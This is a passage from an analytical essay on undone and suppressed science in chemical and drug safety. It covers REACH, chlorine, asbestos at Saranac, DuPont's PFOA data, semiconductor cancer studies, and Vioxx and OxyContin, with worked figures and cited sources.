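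*Science evolves but outdated testing and static risk management in the US*, published in 2024, reports that more than 42,000 listed industrial chemicals are in current use. It calls the gaps in safety data extensive and reports that, among ingredients added to food, fewer than a quarter had a feeding study good enough to calculate a safe level of exposure, and fewer than a tenth had data on reproduction or development. A separate law covers food additives, so these figures do not measure what the 2016 amendments achieved.

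### The European rule of "no data, no market"

Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with a file of safety data. The required data increase with tonnage. A company without the required data cannot legally sell the substance, so it has a reason to test, which is roughly the reverse of the incentive under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976.

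But a registered file may still be poor. The European Chemicals Agency checks that every file is complete before it issues a registration number, but examines the quality of only a share of them, at first a minimum of 5 per cent and later 20 per cent. Companies may also leave out a test if they can justify it, for example by citing data on a similar chemical, as sponsors did in the American programme. The agency and German government scientists have found many files with missing data or weak justifications. In 2011, *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, a study of which chemicals scientists write about, noted that the agency's information still had gaps.

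The other weakness is that the companies supply the evidence. For *Toxic Ignorance* (2022), which takes its title from the EDF report, Boullier and Henry observed two European expert panels, one working under REACH and the other recommending exposure limits for workers. At a meeting of the second panel in March 2014, a researcher presented results from their industry-funded study of formaldehyde, a known carcinogen. The industry had commissioned the study to challenge the panel's proposed limit, which companies considered too costly. The experts noticed that all 41 subjects were men, whereas a similar study a few years earlier had included ten women among its 21 subjects. Even so, the new study had a lasting effect on the debate.

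Boullier and Henry do not think this influence depends on corruption. The experts have to deliver an opinion, and they use the available data, which mostly come from industry and follow standard test methods. So a rule that makes companies test can end one kind of undone science and leave another in place, because companies still influence which questions the tests can answer. This is a reason to check the design of studies more closely, and perhaps to have somebody else run them, but not to return to a system in which most chemicals had no studies.

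### Chlorine and the science nobody could finish

REACH and the American act both deal mainly with one substance at a time. In the early 1990s some critics argued that this approach could never work for chlorinated chemicals, a family of many thousands that includes the pesticide DDT and the PCB oils once common in electrical equipment. Frickel and colleagues use interviews by Jeff Howard to describe the dispute, which centred on pollution in the Great Lakes. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an official body that advises the United States and Canada, wanted governments to treat the whole class as suspect and phase out most major uses of chlorine.

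The Commission reasoned that factories produce chlorinated compounds in mixtures that nobody can precisely predict or control. A regulator who studies only the intended product will miss the by-products formed along with it and the substances formed as it breaks down. Together these may number in the tens or even hundreds of thousands, and critics expected a long series of them to reach people's bodies before anyone had documented the harm. Systematic testing was therefore undoable in Frickel and colleagues' sense, since it would need more money and better technical means than anyone has.

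The figures support the critics. By the mid-1990s, testing one chemical for cancer cost $2 million to $4 million, according to Wagner. The NRC estimated that there was no information on roughly 38,000 unregulated chemicals, and testing them for cancer alone would have cost $75 billion to $150 billion. Testing mixtures would require far more tests, since even 1,000 compounds can form 499,500 pairs. Laboratories are also scarce. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, published in May 2026, describes an American laboratory that had run 1,587 acute tests on 271 chemicals by 1980, which probably no single laboratory could repeat today. It concludes that the imbalance between chemical production and the capacity to assess the risks is still largely unresolved.

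Industry had a serious case for judging chemicals one by one. Brad Lienhart of the Chlorine Chemistry Council, a trade body, said that "you have to look at each product's physical and chemical characteristics" before predicting what it will do in the environment. Related molecules can differ greatly in how toxic they are and how long they last, so a ban on chlorinated chemicals as a class would remove harmless and useful compounds along with dangerous ones. Companies would also have little reason to develop safer chlorinated products, because these would face the same presumption of harm as DDT.

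The size of the backlog is debatable too. *Knowledge Information Sharing Study* (2020), by the UN Environment Programme and the chemical industry's international association, estimates that 40,000 to 60,000 industrial chemicals are in commerce worldwide, but that about 6,000 of them make up more than 99 per cent of the volume. It says most of the highest-volume chemicals have enough data for at least some screening. On this view, regulators can test the most important chemicals first. But volume measures neither toxicity nor exposure, and the estimate covers products on sale, whereas the Commission was also worried about by-products and breakdown products.

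A government can't feasibly test every chemical, but a manufacturer only has to test the ones it sells. A cancer test costs $2 million to $4 million. If a company sells a million pounds of a chemical a year at a dollar a pound, the test would use up two to four years of sales, and the company could reasonably object. At a billion pounds a year, the test would cost less than half a per cent of one year's sales, so the size of the whole backlog wouldn't excuse the company from testing its own chemical.

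Critics of chlorine similarly proposed that industry should develop alternatives and make the case for any chlorinated chemical that was both essential and safe. There would presumably be few of these, so companies could afford to study them properly. Research on alternatives was also feasible, but Frickel and colleagues say it lacked money and a large body of scientists after the industry had spent a century focused on chlorine. One informant at the Commission, who did not support the phase-out, conceded that the world could live without chlorine but said that people were "captives of our past".

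The proposal was also incomplete, because nobody had stated how safe a chemical would have to be to qualify. Industry resisted it bitterly, both governments refused to act on it, and the Commission and Greenpeace stopped promoting it in the mid-1990s. An international treaty signed in 2001 required countries to phase out twelve persistent pollutants. All twelve were chlorinated, but the negotiators had listed each one based on the evidence against that substance.

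## Worker health studies: asbestos, PFOA and semiconductor plants

Animal tests can only suggest whether a chemical harms people. The best human evidence usually comes from studying the workers who make or handle it, because they take in much more of it than customers do, often for decades. Wagner adds that exposure tends to be more consistent among workers, which makes its effects easier to measure. But such studies were rare. She cites a 1982 count by Myra Karstadt and Renee Bobal, who found epidemiological studies of only 13 of 75 chemicals known to cause cancer in animals.

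Ignorance of a possible danger can't explain why the other 62 chemicals weren't studied, since cancer in animals is a warning sign. There were some innocent reasons not to study them. A chemical may have had only a few dozen exposed workers, too few for any statistical conclusion, and smoking can obscure the effect of a workplace carcinogen. But outsiders could not easily check which chemicals those reasons applied to, because the employers held the records.

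### What an employer has that an epidemiologist needs

For a cohort study of cancer at a plant, an epidemiologist lists everyone who has ever worked there and traces who has died. To calculate the expected deaths, *E*, she multiplies the years the workers lived through, *n*, by the death rate in the general population, *r*, for each combination of age, sex and period, and adds up the results: *E* = Σ *n* × *r*. Dividing the observed deaths, *O*, by *E* gives the standardised mortality ratio. A ratio of 2 means the workers died of the disease twice as often as other people of the same age and sex.

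Death rates are public, but the list of workers comes from the employer's payroll, and without names and dates of birth an outsider cannot search for death certificates. The employer's personnel files also show who did which job and when, its hygiene records show how much dust or vapour was in the air, and its pension and insurance files often show who has died.

An employer can therefore prevent a study by refusing to share its files, or influence the result by choosing which workers are included. Including thousands of office staff dilutes any effect among the people who handled the chemical. If the study covers only current employees, it misses most of the cancers, because cancer often takes twenty years or more to develop and many of the patients will have retired.

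### Selikoff and the insulation workers' union

Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, and his colleagues studied asbestos without relying on employers' files. They used the membership rolls of two union branches for insulation workers in the New York and New Jersey area. The rolls listed 632 men on 1 January 1943, and the team traced all of them to the end of 1962. A union list probably suited this trade better than any company's payroll, since building workers move from one contractor to another.

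In *Asbestos exposure and neoplasia* (1964), Selikoff's team reported that 45 of the men had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with 6.6 expected from general death rates. Another 29 had died of cancer of the stomach, colon or rectum, compared with 9.4 expected, and twelve had died of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Four of the 255 deaths were from mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is otherwise very rare. The men's exposure had been relatively light and intermittent, which made the result more alarming for people who worked with asbestos all day.

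The team expected 20.5 deaths from other cancers and found 21, so it had not simply underestimated how often men of this age die of cancer. Smoking could not account for the excess lung cancers either. If half of all men smoked and smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by ten, a workforce made up entirely of smokers would have less than twice the average risk (10 divided by 5.5). The insulation workers had nearly seven times the expected number of lung cancer deaths.

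A study of 632 men could settle the matter only because asbestos was so dangerous. If asbestos had raised the risk of lung cancer by half, the team would have seen about ten deaths from it instead of the expected 6.6, and chance alone would produce ten or more about one time in eight. Longer follow-up strengthened the evidence. By the end of 1974, 89 of the men had died of lung cancer, compared with 12.2 expected. Selikoff and the statistician E. C. Hammond had by then begun following all 17,800 members of the union in the United States and Canada.

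### The mice at Saranac

Asbestos manufacturers had evidence of a cancer risk two decades before Selikoff published. It came from the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, which studied dust diseases for industrial sponsors. Its director, LeRoy Gardner, had mice breathe chrysotile, the most widely used type of asbestos, and in 1943 he told the manufacturer Johns-Manville that 81.8 per cent of the mice had developed tumours. *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995) reproduces Gardner's handwritten notes, which show that this was nine of eleven mice.

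The nine tumours ranged from small benign growths to a large lung cancer that had spread to the mouse's liver and spleen. Gardner calculated that tumours were six times as common in the exposed mice as in mice of the same type from the laboratory's other experiments, but he had no control group in the same experiment. The epidemiologist Philip Enterline later questioned whether Gardner had seen anything more than the benign tumours that mice develop spontaneously. Schepers, who became director of the laboratory in the 1950s and wrote partly to defend Gardner's reputation, thinks that most of the tumours were malignant. Somebody removed the slides around 1950, so nobody can re-examine them to settle the question.

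Gardner could not publish without his sponsors' permission. He died in 1946, and two years later the laboratory sent the sponsors a report on its asbestos experiments. The asbestos manufacturer Keasbey & Mattison Company (1948) wrote confidentially to Vandiver Brown, the chief attorney of Johns-Manville, another manufacturer, that the report was the property of those who had paid for the work. The company called the tumour experiments inconclusive and asked for the entire paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (tumour) to be deleted. Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, left the mouse cancers out of the abridged account he published in 1951.

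The experiment used eleven mice and no controls, so "inconclusive" was a fair description, but that was a better reason to repeat the experiment than to delete the paragraph. Gardner had wanted to repeat it with a proper control group and mice that rarely develop cancer. According to Schepers, the sponsors refused any further involvement once Gardner mentioned cancer, and Vorwald told Schepers in 1949 that the laboratory had attempted no cancer research on chrysotile, planned none and needed none. By then, Saranac was a case of both suppressed and undone science, because the sponsors had withheld a result and nobody had run the better study.

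The second study finally began in 1951. After fourteen months, about 17 of the 179 exposed mice (9.5 per cent) had tumours, compared with about 10 of the 181 controls (5.5 per cent), a difference that chance could explain. Schepers reports that by the time all the mice had died, the exposed animals' risk was 5.7 times that of the controls. He gave the figures to the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, which had sponsored the work, and urged Vorwald to publish them, but Vorwald never did.

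Schepers also describes finding a file at Saranac in 1949, when he was a visiting researcher there, on eleven Quebec asbestos workers with cancer, two of them with mesothelioma. He then travelled to Quebec and met the medical directors of two company clinics, who doubted that the companies' asbestos caused cancer because they knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current workers. They had never heard of the eleven cases in the file. Ivan Sabourin, the mining association's chief attorney, had collected those cases and carried them to Gardner by hand. Workers had begun to demand compensation for lung cancer, so Sabourin was gathering cases among men who had left the mines.

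The doctors may well have been sincere. They were responsible only for active employees, so they saw the workers least likely to have developed cancer, while a lawyer handled the rest. A 1958 study of Quebec miners, which the association sponsored, found 19 lung cancers. According to Schepers, it too covered only working miners, and by then the Saranac file held more than 70 cases.

Much of this account rests on Schepers's memory of conversations more than forty years earlier, but the 1948 letter independently supports the most serious part, the removal of the tumour findings. In *The silence*, a review of the industry's conduct, Lilienfeld (1991) concluded that asbestos companies and many of their insurers had systematically developed and then suppressed information about cancer. Selikoff could publish his figures because he did not need the industry's money or its lists of workers.

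### DuPont's inquiry into pregnant workers

DuPont had used PFOA, also known as C8, since 1951 to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. By the early 1980s it had unusually good information about who had been exposed. In 1978 a plant doctor had reviewed the medical records of workers with long-term exposure. The exhibits EPA later listed for its case against the company include dozens of memos from 1981 and 1982 in which DuPont staff reported blood results to company doctors at sites in West Virginia, Canada, Belgium and the Netherlands.

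3M, which supplied the PFOA, notified EPA and DuPont of a possible hazard in March 1981 after seeing eye defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. By 13 April, William Fayerweather of DuPont's epidemiology section had written a 19-page proposal to study pregnancy outcomes among Washington Works employees. The medical staff also drew up a plan to sample the blood of pregnant women.

The blood tests found PFOA in pregnant workers and showed that at least one had passed it to her fetus, according to EPA. The agency's complaint, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger*, said DuPont also learned of similar rare birth defects in two of five babies whose mothers had worked with the chemical. The company moved female employees out of PFOA areas and told them to consult their doctors before becoming pregnant, but did not inform EPA. DuPont's attorneys replied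 that the agency's allegations had no legal basis.

If a defect affects one baby in 1,000, the chance of finding two or more cases in five births, as DuPont did, is about one in 100,000. That calculation overstates the evidence, because people tend to notice clusters after the event and a large company has many small groups of employees in which one might turn up. But DuPont was already looking for birth defects because of the rats. The cluster was a strong reason to carry out Fayerweather's study, though it did not prove that PFOA had harmed the babies.

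DuPont apparently never completed the pregnancy study, and its reason is unclear. One possible explanation is that the original alarm faded. Scientists later attributed the rats' eye defects to how laboratory staff had cut the tissue, which would have weakened the case for studying pregnancies. But that finding would not have explained the two babies, and even if DuPont thought the scare was over, it could still have finished the study to confirm this.

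The inquiry therefore belongs in two places on the six-step scale. The pregnancy study is undone science, because DuPont proposed it, took the first samples and then let it lapse. The blood results belong on a different step because they existed. In March 1982 DuPont wrote to EPA about PFOA crossing the placenta in rats, but left out its data showing the same in a woman. When EPA asked in 1997 for "known toxicological information" on PFOA, DuPont again left out the human data. The agency first saw the human data in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of local residents, sent copies from the company's files.

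Bilott's documents also showed that DuPont had tested drinking water in homes and businesses near the plant. The company knew from 1987 that PFOA levels in some homes exceeded its own limit of one part per billion.

### The penalty of 2005

EPA brought eight counts against DuPont, seven for failing to report information about substantial risks and one for its incomplete answer in 1997. In a December 2005 settlement, DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, which EPA (2005) called the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under any federal environmental law, and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The company admitted no guilt or liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

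The penalty could in theory have been far larger. In a memo explaining the settlement, EPA calculated that the maximum for the human placental data alone was $183.8 million, at $25,000 and later $27,500 for each day from June 1981 to March 2001. But DuPont was prepared to argue that the data merely confirmed the results in animals. If a judge had agreed that the delay did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the agency's policy would have divided the maximum by thirty, to about $6.1 million. DuPont could also have relied on a five-year time limit, which would have reduced the maximum to $16.6 million. EPA expected to win both arguments but did not want to risk a trial.

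None of the eight counts concerned the pregnancy study that DuPont had left unfinished, because the duty to report substantial risks covered only evidence that the company already had. DuPont was liable for withholding the results of a blood test it had run.

### The C8 Science Panel

A court settlement eventually paid for the research. The residents' lawsuit covered about 80,000 people whose drinking water came from one of six contaminated water districts or from contaminated private wells. Under the settlement, which a West Virginia court approved in February 2005, DuPont funded a health survey of 69,030 people in 2005 and 2006, according to the National Academies. The settlement also created the C8 Science Panel, three epidemiologists who were to decide whether PFOA had a "probable link" to human disease, meaning that a link was more likely than not given the available evidence.

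DuPont paid for the panel but did not control it. Lawyers for the company and for the residents chose the members jointly, as West Virginia University's *Science Panel* explains. Both sides agreed in advance to accept the result. If the panel found a probable link between PFOA and a disease, DuPont could no longer dispute in those residents' lawsuits that PFOA could cause that disease. If it found none, the residents gave up their claims for that disease. Neither side could therefore gain much by appointing a scientist whom the other considered biased, and neither could suppress an unwelcome finding.

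The survey measured the chemical in people's blood and recorded their illnesses at about the same time, so it could not always show whether a high level or an illness came first. Diseased kidneys, for example, might clear the chemical more slowly, so the disease would cause the high level rather than result from it. The panel ran further studies in the community to deal with such problems and did not report its final conclusions until October 2012.

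The C8 Science Panel found probable links between PFOA and six conditions. *Science Panel Reports and Findings*, a page by Hill Peterson Carper Bee & Deitzler, one of the residents' law firms, lists them as kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high blood pressure in pregnancy and high cholesterol. The panel found no probable link with many other suspected conditions. Its report on autoimmune diseases linked PFOA to ulcerative colitis but not to rheumatoid arthritis, lupus, type 1 diabetes, Crohn's disease or multiple sclerosis. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the panel also found no probable link with stroke, asthma or learning disabilities in children.

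The panel also found no probable link with birth defects, the harm that had prompted DuPont's inquiry in 1981. PFOA could still have caused the two babies' defects, since women at the plant could have had much heavier exposure than women who drank the local water. But the panel's finding means that Fayerweather's study, if DuPont had finished it, might have reassured everyone about birth defects. The study might also have detected the high blood pressure in pregnancy thirty years sooner, if anyone had measured it.

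### Cancer in chip factories

The American semiconductor industry hesitated for years before paying for a cancer study. Making computer chips involves solvents, acids and toxic gases. Much of the work takes place in clean rooms, where filters protect the chips by removing dust from the air but do not necessarily remove chemical vapours.

In 1999 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, appointed a committee of outside scientists to review the evidence on cancer. The committee reported in 2001 that it had found no positive evidence of a higher risk but that too little research existed to rule one out. The association then paid for a feasibility study to find out whether its members' records were good enough to reconstruct who had worked where. In 2004 it decided to go ahead with the full study, and the results appeared in 2010.

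Critics regarded the long wait as a way of avoiding the question. LaDou and Bailar (2007) complained in *Cancer and Reproductive Risks in the Semiconductor Industry* that American chip makers had, with few exceptions, not supported access for independent studies. The industry could answer that a cohort study based on poor job records would have been worse than none, because wrongly classing exposed workers as unexposed makes a real hazard look smaller. A feasibility study is a normal first step, but eleven years is much longer than it takes to check whether companies have kept their personnel files.

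While the association deliberated, lawyers suing IBM for former workers who blamed their cancers on its San Jose plant obtained the company's file of employee deaths. They gave it to their expert witness, Richard Clapp, an epidemiologist at Boston University. The judge did not let the jury hear his analysis, and the jury found for IBM in 2004. Clapp published the analysis two years later as *Mortality among US employees of a large computer manufacturing company*.

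Clapp had the names of 31,941 people who had died between 1969 and 2001 but no list of living employees, so he couldn't calculate how many deaths to expect. Instead, he compared the share of deaths due to cancer with the share in the general population. The cancer share was 7 per cent higher than expected among men and 15 per cent higher among women. IBM rejected the work as flawed and driven by litigation. The company had also paid researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham for a cohort study of more than 126,000 employees at three plants. That study found fewer cancer deaths overall than expected from general death rates.

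The association's study was larger than Clapp's and used a stronger method. *Cancer Mortality Among US Workers Employed in Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* (Boice et al., 2010) followed 100,081 people who had worked for American chip makers between 1968 and 2002. Among the workers who made chips, the standardised mortality ratio was 0.54 for all causes of death and 0.74 for cancer, meaning that they died of cancer about a quarter less often than the general population.

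These results and Clapp's could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Suppose that general death rates predict 1,000 deaths in a workforce, 250 of them from cancer. With the ratios that Boice and colleagues found, only 540 people die, 185 of them from cancer. Cancer deaths are below the expected number, but deaths from heart disease and other causes are proportionally further below it. Cancer therefore makes up 34 per cent of the deaths instead of 25 per cent, and an analysis like Clapp's would show an excess of more than a third.

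Clapp partly allowed for this by also looking at cancer deaths alone. Among men who had worked in manufacturing, cancers of the brain, kidney, pancreas and skin made up a larger share of these deaths than expected. The number of heart disease deaths doesn't affect this comparison, so the example above can't explain the result. But the comparison still uses shares, so unusually few deaths from one cancer, such as lung cancer in a workforce that smokes little, would raise the shares of all the others.

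Critics also questioned the low ratios in the industry's study. People with steady jobs are healthier on average than the general population, which includes people too ill to work. This "healthy worker effect" can hide a hazard. If a chemical raised the workers' cancer risk from 0.6 to 0.74 of the general rate, the result would still look reassuring. The other common objection is that the follow-up was too short. Many of the workers were still young when it ended, and the asbestos figures show how much later deaths can come.

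Boice and colleagues dealt with the first objection by comparing people who made chips with other employees of the same companies, who presumably had much the same health advantage. The two groups had almost identical cancer death rates, with a ratio of 0.98. The researchers concluded that chip making was not associated with higher mortality from cancer overall or from any particular type. They accepted the second objection in part and recommended regular updates because the workforce was young and few had died. A study of deaths will also miss many cancers that patients survive.

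The study makes a large overall increase in cancer deaths unlikely during the years it covers. It is less informative about rare cancers, or about small groups who handled one especially toxic chemical, because a modest excess among a few hundred people would barely affect the figures for 100,000. The companies' funding is a reason for an independent team to repeat the analysis, but the critics object to the study's design, and their objections would apply whoever had funded it.

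### How much to infer from an avoided study

The study that the chip makers finally paid for found no cancer problem, although before 2010 their hesitation could have looked to a suspicious observer like a sign that they knew of one. Even a company that believes its plant is safe has reasons not to commission a cohort study. Such a study is expensive, it can produce a false alarm by chance, and lawyers can use an ambiguous result in court.

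Bayes' rule shows how much an avoided study should change our minds about whether a hazard is real. We multiply the earlier odds of harm by P(avoid | harm) / P(avoid | no harm), the chance that the firm would avoid the study if the hazard were real divided by the chance that it would if there were no hazard. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent chance of harm, or odds of 1 to 4. If 80 per cent of firms with a real hazard would avoid the study, but so would 60 per cent of firms without one, the odds rise only to 1 to 3, or 25 per cent.

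The inference is stronger if the firm has already seen some results. A company whose first tests look good has more reason to continue, because it can expect a finding it would want to publish. Suppose 80 per cent of firms with a hazard would stop at that point, but only 20 per cent of firms without one. The same starting odds then rise to 1 to 1, or a 50 per cent probability of a hazard. The asbestos sponsors' refusal to repeat Gardner's experiment after reading about his mice is therefore much stronger evidence of a hazard than the chip makers' slowness to begin studies.

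## Drug trials that approval did not require: Vioxx and long-term opioids

A drug company, unlike most chemical makers, has to test its product before selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants two well-controlled trials showing that a drug works, along with safety data from the people who took it. But these trials are often short, and companies often leave out people who are already seriously ill, so the trials can miss a harm that takes a year to appear or mainly affects people with heart disease. Once the drug is on sale, a further trial costs the company money, and the results may force it to withdraw the drug.

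### Vioxx and the comparison with naproxen

The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's brand of the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib, in May 1999. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocked only COX-2, so Merck expected it to be easier on the stomach.

The same property gave scientists a reason to worry about the heart. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which helps blood clot, while blood vessels seemed to rely on COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which prevents clots. Psaty (2004) testified to the US Senate that Merck scientists had hypothesised in November 1996 that patients on Vioxx would have more heart disease than patients on an aspirin-like drug. By April 1998, he said, they also knew of evidence that drugs of this type reduced prostacyclin.

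Merck's early trials showed no such problem. According to Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), about 5,400 arthritis patients had taken part by 1998, and serious clotting events were 0.92 times as common on Vioxx as on older painkillers. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.50 to 1.67, so Vioxx might have halved the risk or raised it by two thirds. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported in *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* that the FDA's medical reviewers had noted that there were few events and that more studies were needed. In a reply to critics of *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, Krumholz, Ross and colleagues (2007) wrote that the trials were short, excluded high-risk patients and did not give patients a heart tracing at the end.

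Merck began a much larger trial, VIGOR, in January 1999. Li, an FDA statistician who reviewed it, wrote that Merck wanted evidence for removing the stomach warning from the Vioxx label. The trial assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Patients stayed in the trial for a median of nine months and could not take aspirin.

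The results came in March 2000. Vioxx cut serious stomach problems by 54 per cent, but 45 of the 4,047 patients on Vioxx had a serious clotting event, compared with 19 of the 4,029 on naproxen, a ratio of 2.38. Heart attacks accounted for most of the difference. They affected 0.4 per cent of the Vioxx group and 0.1 per cent of the naproxen group, according to a Merck press release quoted on the website of the law firm Beasley Allen.

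VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen prevented them, because it stops platelets from clumping much as aspirin does. The 1996 hypothesis that Psaty described would also hold if the comparison drug protected the heart, so Merck did not invent this explanation to excuse a bad result.

However, the explanation required naproxen to be remarkably protective. If Vioxx had no effect and naproxen prevented a fraction *f* of clotting events, the ratio between the groups would be 1/(1 − *f*). To produce VIGOR's ratio of 2.38, naproxen would have had to prevent 58 per cent of these events, whereas aspirin prevents roughly a quarter in people at high risk. Merck pointed out that VIGOR's margin of error allowed for an effect the size of aspirin's. At the bottom of the interval, a ratio of 1.39, naproxen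 would need to prevent only 28 per cent. So Merck could be right if chance had greatly exaggerated the difference.

Merck had better evidence from its other trials, which it pooled in September 2000. Heart attacks, strokes and related deaths were 1.69 times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen, but 0.84 times as common as on placebo and 0.79 times as common as on other painkillers. We would expect this pattern if naproxen protected patients and Vioxx did not harm them. But the confidence interval for the placebo comparison included an increase of 38 per cent, and many of the patients in that comparison had taken less Vioxx than those in VIGOR. In February 2001 the FDA's outside advisers concluded that VIGOR alone could not show which drug explained the difference.

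KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn* reports a later analysis that was less favourable to Merck. Peter Juni and colleagues combined trials conducted before 2001 and found about twice as many heart attacks among people taking Vioxx as among people taking placebo or older painkillers. In Juni's view, the effect was already "both substantial and unlikely to be a chance finding" by the end of 2000. If he was right, Merck could have found the risk by analysing its existing data differently. Even if Merck was right that the data were reassuring, it needed a trial designed to study the heart to be sure.

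### The heart trial that Merck planned and dropped

In August 2001 the cardiologist Eric Topol and two colleagues wrote that such a trial was mandatory. Topol (2004) recalls in *Failing the Public Health* that they wanted it done in people with coronary artery disease, many of whom also have arthritis.

Merck announced in December 2001 that it would run heart trials of its COX-2 drugs. It considered comparing Vioxx with an older painkiller in arthritis patients, but after consulting experts it chose a placebo, which meant finding people who did not need daily pain relief. By early 2002, according to California Healthline's *New Documents Raise Questions About Merck's Knowledge of Vioxx Risk*, a summary of a New York Times report, Merck had a 70-page protocol for a trial of 20,000 patients with acute coronary syndrome, in which heart disease causes chest pain. It had contacted outside researchers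 to run the trial and asked another company for an anti-ulcer drug. The trial was due to produce data by March 2004. Merck's executives stopped the project in mid-March 2002, days before the researchers planned to send the protocol to the FDA.

Merck later gave the FDA's advisers three reasons. These patients were medically unstable, and Vioxx could still cause bleeding, fluid retention and heart failure. They would all need aspirin, which might hide any tendency of Vioxx to cause clots. And nobody could be sure how the results would apply to ordinary arthritis patients.

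The point about aspirin is a good one, because aspirin could have made a harmful drug look safe. The New York Times also reported that the trial stopped while Merck and the FDA were finishing heated negotiations over the drug's label. Merck denied any connection, and the timing alone does not prove one.

Merck's doubt about applying the results to arthritis patients is harder to accept, because its replacement plan had the same weakness. The company decided to combine heart data from three placebo-controlled trials, with more than 25,000 participants in total, that tested whether Vioxx could prevent cancer or its return. One of them, APPROVe, enrolled people who had had colon polyps removed and excluded anyone with a history of cardiovascular disease, according to Karha and Topol. The largest of the three did not begin until 2003 and was meant to last six years.

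Merck's research head, Peter Kim, also said that it would have been difficult to enrol people with pain in a long placebo trial, Pink Sheet reported. It would also be unethical to leave people in serious pain for years without treatment. But neither objection rules out comparing Vioxx with another painkiller. Merck told the FDA's advisers that arthritis patients need to know the relative risks and benefits of their options, and a trial against ibuprofen or diclofenac would have addressed that need.

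Merck may have refused earlier as well. Saunders Lawyers' *Recall Timeline* claims that Merck executives rejected a study of Vioxx's heart risks in May 2000, noting that "the implied message is not favorable". A complete memo to that effect would be strong evidence of strategic ignorance. But the timeline comes from a law firm, quotes only a fragment of a sentence, and doesn't identify the writer or any other reasons they gave.

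Merck's board hired a former federal judge, John Martin, to investigate. According to Merck, he concluded after 20 months that senior management had acted with integrity, though he did not endorse everything employees had done. Claims Journal reported that he acknowledged cynics might call the report a whitewash and pointed to its size as evidence of independence. The Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* quoted a skeptical securities lawyer with no part in the litigation, who said of lawyers in Martin's position, "We're not paid to be impartial."

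### How a polyp trial answered the question

The APPROVe trial assigned 2,587 people to 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo for three years, according to NEJM Clinician. Topol reports that 3.5 per cent of the Vioxx group had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9 per cent of the placebo group. The difference emerged after 18 months of treatment. Because the control group took a placebo rather than naproxen, Merck could not attribute the difference to a protective effect of naproxen. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

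Topol called the discovery happenstance. Kim replied for Merck, telling reporters that the company had added a heart safety measure to APPROVe after VIGOR. Both were partly right, because Merck was watching for heart attacks but had designed the trial to study polyps and had started enrolling patients before it saw the VIGOR results.

The cancelled trial would have produced data only about six months before APPROVe did. The earlier delay mattered more. If Merck had started a trial of the same length in mid-2000, soon after VIGOR, it could have had an answer in mid-2002, more than two years before the withdrawal.

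Topol argued that a suitable trial would have cost a fraction of the more than $100 million a year that Merck spent advertising Vioxx to consumers. APPROVe found 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 people over three years, or 16,000 among a million people taking the drug. Even a $100 million trial would have been worth its cost if avoiding one heart attack or stroke was worth more than $100 million / (0.25 × 0.8 × 16,000), or about $31,000. This assumes a one in four chance in 2000 that Vioxx was harmful and an 80 per cent chance that the trial would detect the harm. It also uses hindsight about the size of the harm, but VIGOR had already found a difference of about 6 per 1,000 in nine months.

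### The heart attacks missing from the VIGOR paper

The New England Journal of Medicine published VIGOR in November 2000. Five years later, *Expression of Concern*, by Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, reported in the journal that the submitted data had omitted three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. Including them raised the number of heart attacks on Vioxx from 17 to 20, and the ratio of heart attacks on Vioxx to those on naproxen from 4.25 to 5. A Merck memo from July 2000 indicated that at least two of the VIGOR paper's authors had known about the extra cases four and a half months before publication.

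Merck answered that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. It had told the FDA about them in 2000 and presented them publicly in February 2001, according to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, added that the journal's editor had admitted under oath to having known of the later data since August 2001, when another journal published them. Mayer was replying to Krumholz and colleagues, all four of whom had consulted for lawyers suing Merck.

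The omission from the published paper was a milder offence than DuPont's silence about its blood tests, because the regulator had the figures. Even if the paper had reported all 20 heart attacks, readers would still not have known whether Vioxx had raised the risk or naproxen had lowered it. The trial that Merck did not run might have settled that question.

### What lay behind OxyContin's claim about abuse

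Purdue Pharma won approval in 1995 for OxyContin, a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone. The label stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue later pleaded guilty to federal crimes connected with its opioid marketing.

An abuse liability study measures how likely people are to take a drug for its psychoactive effect, and how easily they can do so. Typically, volunteers who have used similar drugs recreationally take the new drug, a comparison drug and a placebo on different days without knowing which is which. They then rate each one on scales such as "Drug Liking" and "Take Drug Again", both cited in a review by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts. Laboratory staff can also crush or dissolve the tablets to see how quickly the drug comes out. The FDA could sometimes assess abuse liability without new experiments, using a drug's chemistry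 and its similarity to other drugs, much as chemical companies inferred one substance's toxicity from another's.

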